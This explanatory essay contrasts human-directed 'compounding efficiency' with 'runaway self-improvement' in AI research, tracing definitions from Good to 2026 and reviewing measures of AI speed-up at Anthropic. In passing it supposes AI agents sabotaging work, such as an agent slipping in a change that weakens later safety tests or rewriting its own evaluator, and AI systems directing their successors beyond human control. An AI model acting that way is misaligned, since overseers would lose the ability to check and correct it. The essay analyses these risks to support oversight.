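# Compounding Efficiency and Runaway Self-Improvement: Who Directs AI Progress When AI Does the Research

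## What separates human-directed acceleration from runaway self-improvement?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their day. For most of the field's history people did all of this work, but AI systems now do a large share of it. This could lead to two different futures. Under *compounding efficiency*, AI does most of the work of AI development while people set the research directions and judge the results. Under *runaway self-improvement*, AI systems choose, carry out and judge the work on their successors, and each generation speeds up the next. A successor is the next AI system, which the present one has built in whole or in part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement can run through a whole arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers,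 and need not be a single program rewriting its own code.

The two futures could look much the same to an outsider for a good while, since in both, machines write the code and models improve quickly. The difference lies in a fairly small number of decisions, and finding them takes some knowledge of how companies build a model.

### What goes into a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Next comes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this later stage as the one in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. A full training run uses a great deal of computing power, so researchers first test their ideas at a small scale, and they spend much of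 their working time on these trials.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run the experiments, which for large runs means spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the same work into six categories and over sixty tasks, some as specific as detecting and fixing a training run that has started to go wrong.

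For the question of who steers, the division between execution and direction-setting matters more. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), describe how tasks change as an employee gains experience. A newcomer is told that the export button is broken and fixes it. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Fixing the button and diagnosing the network are both *execution*, which means pursuing a goal someone else set. Deciding what to build is *direction-setting*, which also includes deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Research taste is skill at direction-setting.

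Execution can include a surprising amount of invention. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance; the agents closed 97%. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Favaro and Clark call this direction-setting the only meaningful role that humans played.

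### Three futures

Favaro and Clark then sketch three ways things might go from here.

The trend might stall. Growth that looks exponential can level off, and the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data. In that case the field would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the design that underlies today's frontier models. Chips or electricity could also run short. Favaro and Clark include this future for completeness but think it unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. That is a reasonable bet, but those measurements can't rule out a stall, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

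Efficiency might instead compound while people still set directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark think the world is probably heading here, based on evidence that includes AI writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic by May 2026. They imagine a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The human part of the process then limits its speed, a constraint computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If checking results takes a fifth of the total time and can't be sped up, the whole process can never go more than five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Anthropic has met a mild version of this problem, with people unable to review code as fast as AI produces it.

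In the remaining future, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace of progress then depends on computing power and how quickly the systems find ways to need less of it, rather than on human working time. Favaro and Clark expect people to move mostly into oversight and verification of a growing "virtual lab" that AI systems run. They don't estimate how likely this future is, but they call it plausible if current trends continue. They also say that it is not inevitable, and warn that it could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

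They call this last future full recursive self-improvement, but other authors use "recursive self-improvement" for any loop in which AI helps make better AI, which would include compounding efficiency. "Runaway self-improvement" is narrower because it requires both that AI systems direct the work and that the work speeds up from one generation to the next.

### One project on both paths

Suppose a company wants to train its next model with less computing power and no loss of capability. Here is how the project might go on each path.

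| Step | Compounding efficiency | Runaway self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the problem | A research lead decides that training cost matters more than the other candidates | An AI system compares possible projects and settles on training cost |
| Proposing methods | AI agents suggest dozens of changes to the training recipe; the lead crosses some out | AI agents suggest the changes and rank them |
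| Coding and running small trials | AI agents do it | AI agents do it |
| Judging the results | AI agents write the analysis; people decide whether the saving is real | AI agents decide which results to trust and which lines of work to drop |
| Using the new recipe in a full training run | People approve the run | An AI system commits the computing power |
| Spending what the company saved | People choose between a cheaper model, a stronger one and more safety testing | An AI system chooses, and may put everything into research on its successor |

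The coding and the trials look identical on both paths and would fill most of the working hours, so the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of which path a company is on. The rows that differ between the paths involve much less labour.

Epoch AI's rating scale for automation helps distinguish human-directed acceleration from runaway self-improvement. It goes from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic rated its own research and development on this scale and found that in August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology outlet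 IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads and so makes more important decisions, such as where to take AI research. The scale does not quite measure this shift. AI could lead every coding and testing task in the table, and the company would still be on the path of compounding efficiency as long as people made the requests and could tell whether the answers were good. The ratings that matter most are for tasks such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. Epoch AI deliberately split these tasks more finely because people disagree about how much taste they take.

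The row on judging the results is the hardest to pin down. A research lead who signs off on an analysis without being able to follow it appears to be in the left-hand column but has in practice moved to the right. Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight covers this case, because it says people have oversight of AI research only to the extent that they both understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By that standard, a company could drift from one path to the other without anyone deciding that it should.

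People can also judge AI research in advance, by setting the test it has to pass. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on improving the safety of AI systems, distinguishes loops that improve a system against a fixed outside test from open-ended loops that also change the test. Suppose the company's researchers write a strict test of training cost and capability, and AI agents then spend a month trying to do better on it without anyone checking individual results. Human judgement still decides what counts as success, but only as long as the agents aren't allowed to rewrite the test.

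*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology research campaign with people at the top of such a loop. An automated system, PRAXIST, proposed, built and evaluated candidate programs in parallel. A second layer of AI read PRAXIST's logs and code and answered questions about them, such as why a score had moved. One researcher and PRAXIST's developers worked above both layers, and they were the ones who rewrote the machinery underneath. In the paper's account, full recursive self-improvement would move that top layer inside the system, where it would be improved too.

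### Three questions that the contrast runs together

Human-directed acceleration and runaway self-improvement differ in who chooses the direction of research. Knowing who chooses doesn't settle whether each advance speeds up the next or whose aims the progress serves, though people who discuss the two paths often assume it does.

In the training project, a more efficient recipe does not automatically make anyone better at finding the next one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that current research systems in general make training more efficient but not the research process itself. The feedback loop closes only if the gain goes back into the research, and a human manager can choose to do that as easily as an AI system can. For example, the company could use the saved computing power for more experiments, or train a stronger model and set it to work as a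 researcher.

AI self-improvement may stall even when no people are involved. If AI systems in a fully automated laboratory find an improvement worth 10 points on some scale of research ability, and each further improvement is 70% as large as the last because the easy ideas are found first, the gains run 10, 7, 4.9 and so on, levelling off at a total of about 33 points. If each improvement is instead 110% as large as the last, the gains run 10, 11, 12.1 and keep growing, although the laboratory is no more automated than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states that self-amplification begins when an improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also make the outcome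 depend on whether feedback overcomes diminishing returns, and think it could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that autonomous improvement may also stall because the systems run out of good enough ways to check their own work.

Research can also speed up while people direct it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Globaia, summarising the same findings, adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

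The estimated doubling is uncertain. It ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI is speeding up AI research under human direction. But a one-off doubling falls short of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which capabilities grow ever faster with no increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. To show self-sustaining acceleration, METR would need to see each speed-up produce the next.

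Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives uncertainty about alignment as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. On this view, nobody can yet be sure what a system that designs its own successor would aim at, so people should stay able to correct it.

But AI could choose the research and still serve human purposes. Favaro and Clark allow that models building their successors might be aligned well enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't find any. They also describe the opposite outcome, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

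Human direction also doesn't determine which humans benefit. One use Favaro and Clark foresee for compounding efficiency is an authoritarian government's surveillance of whole populations, and Chan and colleagues warn that laboratories with far fewer researchers could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks. Nor does human direction guarantee that the machines doing the work share the director's purpose. In the training project, an agent that writes the code might slip in a change that weakens later safety tests, even if the research lead picks the problem and approves the final run, and a person makes every decision in the left-hand column of the table.

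## How has the safety literature defined the two paths?

The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the field of AI safety, and the first people to write about it imagined a machine designing its own replacement. Later writers also considered companies, tools and the world economy, and some described something much closer to compounding efficiency. Their definitions rarely agree, so a claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can be true under one and false under another.

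### Good's argument and its weak step

The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the idea at least three times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined people teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it for a larger and more economical design. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. The version people still quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its argument goes like this:

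1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then leave human intelligence far behind. *(Diminishing returns can break this step.)*
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

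Step 3 is fairly well supported if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, since a machine that designs better than its makers should be able to improve on what they made. But one better machine is not enough for an explosion, because later gains might shrink and capability might level off not far above where it started. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned it.

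Yudkowsky takes the missing premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose proportionality thesis holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis could easily be false, because on many computing problems performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000). If the system puts those 3 units back in as extra work, 1,003 units produce about 3.0013, and another round adds almost nothing.

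In 1962 Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", which would leave people with machines that could search, translate and write uninspired music very quickly. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. The editor of the 1962 volume came closer to the real difficulty by noting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, which can be true even if there is no ceiling.

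In Good's 1962 account, people still ask for the new design, so they set the goal and the machine carries it out. In his 1965 paper, Good went further and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess at. But he still left room for people to decide what the machines were for. In his 1959 lecture, he had said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". People often quote his claim about the last invention without its condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

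Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, restored that condition and credited Good with capturing the essence of the "runaway". Vinge distinguished this runaway from the ever accelerating technological progress that the mathematician John von Neumann had described as approaching a "singularity", because he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential and expected that progress without it would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This is an early version of the contrast between the two paths, although Vinge based it on how intelligent the machines are, not on who directs them.

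### A machine with no fixed part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved the loop inside a single system. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions from 28 publications, includes his description of a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The text appeared in 2007, but Yudkowsky had told a mailing list in 2006 that he wrote it in 2002 and had since changed many of his opinions (Yudkowsky, 2006).

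On this account, improvement is recursive when it also improves whatever is doing the improving. Human culture doesn't qualify, because although knowledge has piled up faster and faster as each discovery helps with the next, the brains making the discoveries have stayed much the same. A seed AI that improved its own design would also become better at designing.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need programmers at first. He described a stage at which the AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. This describes compounding efficiency well. At a later stage, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Open-ended self-improvement begins after that, when making every improvement it can see leaves the AI smart enough to see new ones. From then on, it no longer needs programmers.

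Yudkowsky said that programmers would dominate the early stages and that nobody could rely on an unintelligent core to raise its own intelligence. The popular definition leaves out most of this. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site for people interested in rationality and AI, describes a system that starts with minimal intelligence and improves itself by rewriting its own code "without human intervention". Under this definition, the system is fully autonomous from the start.

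Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that natural selection has produced ever more elaborate organisms, but those organisms have rarely changed how selection works, with sex as one of the exceptions. Similarly, people invent science and technology with brains they can't redesign. He called the part that produces these results but stays the same a *protected* level. An AI that understood and could rewrite its whole design would have no such level, so he saw little reason to extend historical growth curves to it.

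The 2013 paper turns the disagreement into a question about one number, *k*, which Yudkowsky borrows from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies away and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky warns that this is an illustration and not an argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent, and uses it to sort three positions on the return from reinvesting intelligence:

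- **Fizzle**, with *k* below 1. People can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have gone, and millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one.
- **Combustion**, with *k* slightly above 1. AI adds to a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science.
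- **Explosion**, with *k* well above 1 and a short delay. An AI improves its own software or gets hold of more hardware, then uses the gain at once without waiting for new chip factories.

The speed of a chain reaction depends heavily on the delay between generations. When Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reaction in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms release late. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent in AI is the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to lead to a further improvement.

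### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the same process with a formula in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to *optimisation power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the amount of competent design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so any prediction depends on how the two quantities change.

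Bostrom then defines a *crossover*, the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everybody else's does. Suppose a project gets 70 units of effort from people and outside tools and 30 from the AI, so it hasn't reached the crossover. If the AI improves until it supplies 80 units while the other sources still supply 70, the project has passed the crossover, and most of the effort now grows whenever the AI improves.

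*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, reconstructs the case for an explosion. In this argument, recalcitrance probably falls or holds steady as AI approaches human level, while the effort put into improving it rises. The system then progresses quickly and reaches the crossover within minutes to years. After that, effort rises even faster, in line with the AI's own ability, and the system soon becomes superintelligent if recalcitrance doesn't grow much in the meantime.

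The assumption that recalcitrance won't grow much is the same weak step as in Good's argument. If recalcitrance doubles every time optimisation power doubles, progress continues at the same pace, however much of the work the AI does.

Reaching the crossover is a separate problem. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6* grants that an exciting project attracts more effort, but notes that this happens routinely without any project coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. Bostrom does not indicate how large the effort would get or where the crossover lies. This objection was strong when the scenario involved one small project, but it is weaker for a frontier company that already uses its AI throughout its research, though such a company still buys its chips and borrows many of its ideas from outside.

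Bostrom's crossover depends only on who contributes the effort, so people may still be steering after it. A company's AI could do nine tenths of the work on its successor, well past the crossover, and the company would still be on the path of compounding efficiency if people chose the projects and judged the results.

### Many people, many tools

Hanson's half of the debate begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often improve one another, as when tool A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. UberTool finds an especially promising set of such tools, keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make further improvements, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this could happen. He says that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human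 history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up among a large community of makers and users.

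Yudkowsky answered that little of what Engelbart's team produced made the team better at producing more. In terms of his argument about protected levels, the team had better software but the same brains. Hanson had already tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in June 2008, five months before he raised Engelbart's case. He argued that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but he found the three jumps similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant the theory to yield such simple predictions, and questioned whether "capability growth rate" was a clear enough measure to test them.

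One team's failure is limited evidence, and Engelbart's tools could not design experiments, as today's AI agents can. Hanson made a more lasting point when he wrote that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't necessarily bring the wisdom to do it usefully. This is the distinction between execution and research taste, which he drew when AI could do very little of either.

Cunningham quotes a 2008 article in which Hanson suggested that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years or so, might come to double in between a week and a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky largely over whether one project could get there far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that information leaks and shared standards would let competitors keep up.

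Eric Drexler applied the idea of many cooperating tools to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a growing range of AI services, each doing a bounded job, rather than one general agent. One service might propose changes to a training method while another tests the results. As companies automate research and development, these services help produce better services. The process is recursive because AI improves AI, but it does not require any agent to improve itself, and people can keep choosing which services to develop. Of the older accounts, this is the closest to compounding efficiency.

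Drexler's definition puts no limit on speed, so a set of services could improve as quickly as a seed AI if the returns were high enough. But developers may not be content with bounded jobs, because an agent that takes a broad request and works on it for days, as current coding agents already do, saves people a lot of trouble.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Cunningham quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes the two paths by what an observer would see. A fast takeoff looks like a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one like a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

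Suppose world output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output reaches 2.13 times its starting level over the first four years, so this is a slow takeoff. If output instead grows by 3%, 3%, 4% and 5% and then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff is fast, because people had no comparable warning.

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the economist William Nordhaus, whose definition is also in Cunningham's collection, used "Singularity" for anything above 20%. Christiano's test also doesn't cover who directs the work. AI systems could run the whole economy and the takeoff could still count as slow, or they could transform research inside one company long before world output changed noticeably.

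### The vocabulary of 2025 and 2026

The old terms became confusing once companies started reporting how much of their research AI was doing. Two researchers at METR found people using "recursive self-improvement" in three senses. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI to better AI. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The METR researchers stopped using it as a technical term and now write about whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

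Eth and Davidson define the automation of AI research separately from the acceleration it might cause. They call the systems that would do this research AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, or ASARA. Cunningham quotes their definition as systems able to substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies. A separate hypothesis is that ASARA might lead to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI becomes dramatically more capable through better software alone.

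A second 2025 paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, defines ASARA more strictly, as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times the research labour. Under the original definition, a company could reach ASARA by replacing each researcher with one AI of equal speed, without increasing its research labour.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, comes closer to addressing who directs the research. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, which would have to include deciding what is worth trying.

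#### What happens if the people leave

Ajeya Cotra, in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (April 2026) on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defines automation by what would happen if people could no longer do any of the work. Farming has tractors and combine harvesters, but with no people at all it would produce nothing. Cotra names three points at which that would change:

- **Adequacy**: machines on their own can keep some output going, however little.
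- **Parity**: removing the machines would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would raise productivity, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of research progress a year. If it would make 5 without its people and 30 without its AI, it has reached adequacy but not parity. If it would make 60 without its people and 10 without its AI, it has reached parity, though people still do a good deal that the AI can't do as well. Cotra earlier defined full automation as the point where the leading company would lose less than 25% of its progress if it fired its whole technical staff, so this laboratory would have to make more than 75 units without its people. If it would make 101 without them, it has reached supremacy. The losses from removing people and from removing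 AI needn't add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and then to the physical production of AI, including chips and power plants, for a total of six. In April 2026 she thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy in AI research, because agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. As she says, nobody is likely to notice adequacy when it comes, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely keep it going.

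These milestones are about whether AI needs people, and a company could pass all three with people still in charge. At parity, people would have strong practical reasons to stay involved. At supremacy, they would slow the work down, so human direction would continue only if somebody thought it was worth the delay. Compounding efficiency would then be a policy that competition could gradually weaken.

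#### Prosaic and maximalist

Clark (2026) used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely in *Import AI 460*, a newsletter published the same month as his essay with Favaro. He distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously designs its own successor, from a "more prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate. Clark thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic, mainly because the company's staff and AI merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in earlier years. He adds that the evidence isn't conclusive and that AI has not yet produced an idea that changes a field.

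The prosaic version is compounding efficiency under another name, provided people keep directing the work. But producing eight times as much code speeds up one part of the job, and doesn't by itself show that the gains compound.

#### Who checks the improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 technical papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its answers, tools or memory while in use, and in 340 it generates data or rewards for its own training. Another 318 cover improving the evaluator (whatever decides that one result is better than another), and 139 cover automating research itself. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

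They also grade each loop by who validates the improvement. A person may review every change, or a program may score the changes automatically while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for closed loops that also alter their own evaluators. Almost everything in the survey is *bounded self-refinement*, in which the system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, usually with people auditing.

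That finding covers only published research. Frontier companies keep much of their most advanced work private, a gap the survey acknowledges, so it can't show how closed the loops inside those companies are. One person also did all the classifying, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second search were largely off topic. None of these limitations seriously undermines the broad pattern.

Setting direction involves choosing the objective as well as checking results. Chen and colleagues point out that both of the survey's scales take the objective as given. A system that checks its own progress towards a goal people chose would therefore fall in the same cell as one that chose its own goal.

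### Autonomy and acceleration compared

The table below places each definition by what it requires, which may differ from what its author expects. Hanson, for instance, expected enormous growth, but his definition requires only mutual improvement among tools, which can be slow. Runaway self-improvement requires both high autonomy and strong acceleration, while most of the definitions require only one of these.

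| Term | Author | Autonomy required | Acceleration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good | High: machines design the later machines, though people may set their aims | High: far faster than any earlier science |
| Seed AI at the open-ended stage | Yudkowsky | Full: progress continues without programmers | Each round of improvement must open up another; no set speed |
| Crossover | Bostrom | The system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does | None |
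| Mutual improvement of tools | Hanson | None | None |
| AI services | Drexler | AI does research tasks; people can choose the services | None |
| Slow takeoff | Christiano | None | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one |
| Fast takeoff | Christiano | None | World output doubles in one year with no complete four-year doubling first |
| ASARA, original version | Eth and Davidson | AI can replace any remote research worker | None |
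| Adequacy | Cotra | AI could keep research going alone, however slowly | None |
| Parity | Cotra | Research would suffer more from losing AI than from losing people | None |
| Supremacy | Cotra | Research would go better without people | None beyond the gain from removing people |
| Prosaic recursive self-improvement | Clark | AI assistance is enough | A compounding speed-up in laboratories' productivity |
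| Maximalist recursive self-improvement | Clark | Full: AI designs its own successor | None |
| Bounded self-refinement | Chen and colleagues | Any level, against a fixed outside evaluator | None |
| Open-ended recursive self-improvement | Chen and colleagues | Full: no human review, and the system can change its evaluator | None |
| Compounding efficiency | – | AI does most of the work; people set directions and judge results | No set amount |
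| Runaway self-improvement | – | Full: AI chooses, carries out and judges the work | Each generation speeds up the next |

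## How much faster does AI make research that people still direct?

Compounding efficiency depends on AI making the people who direct research more productive. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure this by counting code, timing AI on a fixed task, asking staff how much it helps, and recording how much computing power goes to it. The results range from 1.4 to 100 times, mostly because the methods measure different things.

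### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code generated by other software rather than typed by people. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

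Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution". A contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the rise from 80% to 90% may come partly from a different way of counting.

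Claude's share of the code is not enough to work out the speed-up. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the team is no faster. Output per engineer is a more useful measure. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. METR researcher Kwa (2026) puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. The prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter.

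That last jump is hard to accept as reported. It implies that output rose more than fivefold in three months, after rising about 40% in the previous three. Agents may have become much more independent over the summer, or Anthropic may have changed what it counts. It described the earlier figure as code merged and the later one as code contributed, and without a definition, outsiders can't tell how much of the jump is real.

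Even a perfect count of code would overstate the gain in research, partly because AI can write more lines than a task needs. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who could use AI on some tasks but not others. The ten who completed tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.

People also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody had thought the job worth four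 years of an engineer's time, so counting it as four years of progress would be a mistake.

Kwa adds that writing code with AI is often fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### A test with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs one test that avoids most of these problems. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

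Extra lines of code and optimistic opinions can't improve this result, so the comparison between models is strong evidence that AI has become much better at this kind of execution. The number 52 is less informative because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A program that nobody has tuned may have a lot of room for improvement, while one that experts have worked on for years might get only a few per cent faster. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. A person with several weeks might also get well past 4.

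Real projects rarely have a goal this clear. Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at its staff's most open-ended tasks without needing correction. The rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one and found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. The success rate is weaker evidence than the speed test, because another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

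### Asking people and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Earlier polls were smaller. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model.

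METR (2026) asked similar questions of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and tried to separate speed from value. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. For value, it asked how much more useful the person's work had become to their team or its leaders, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version of the value question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

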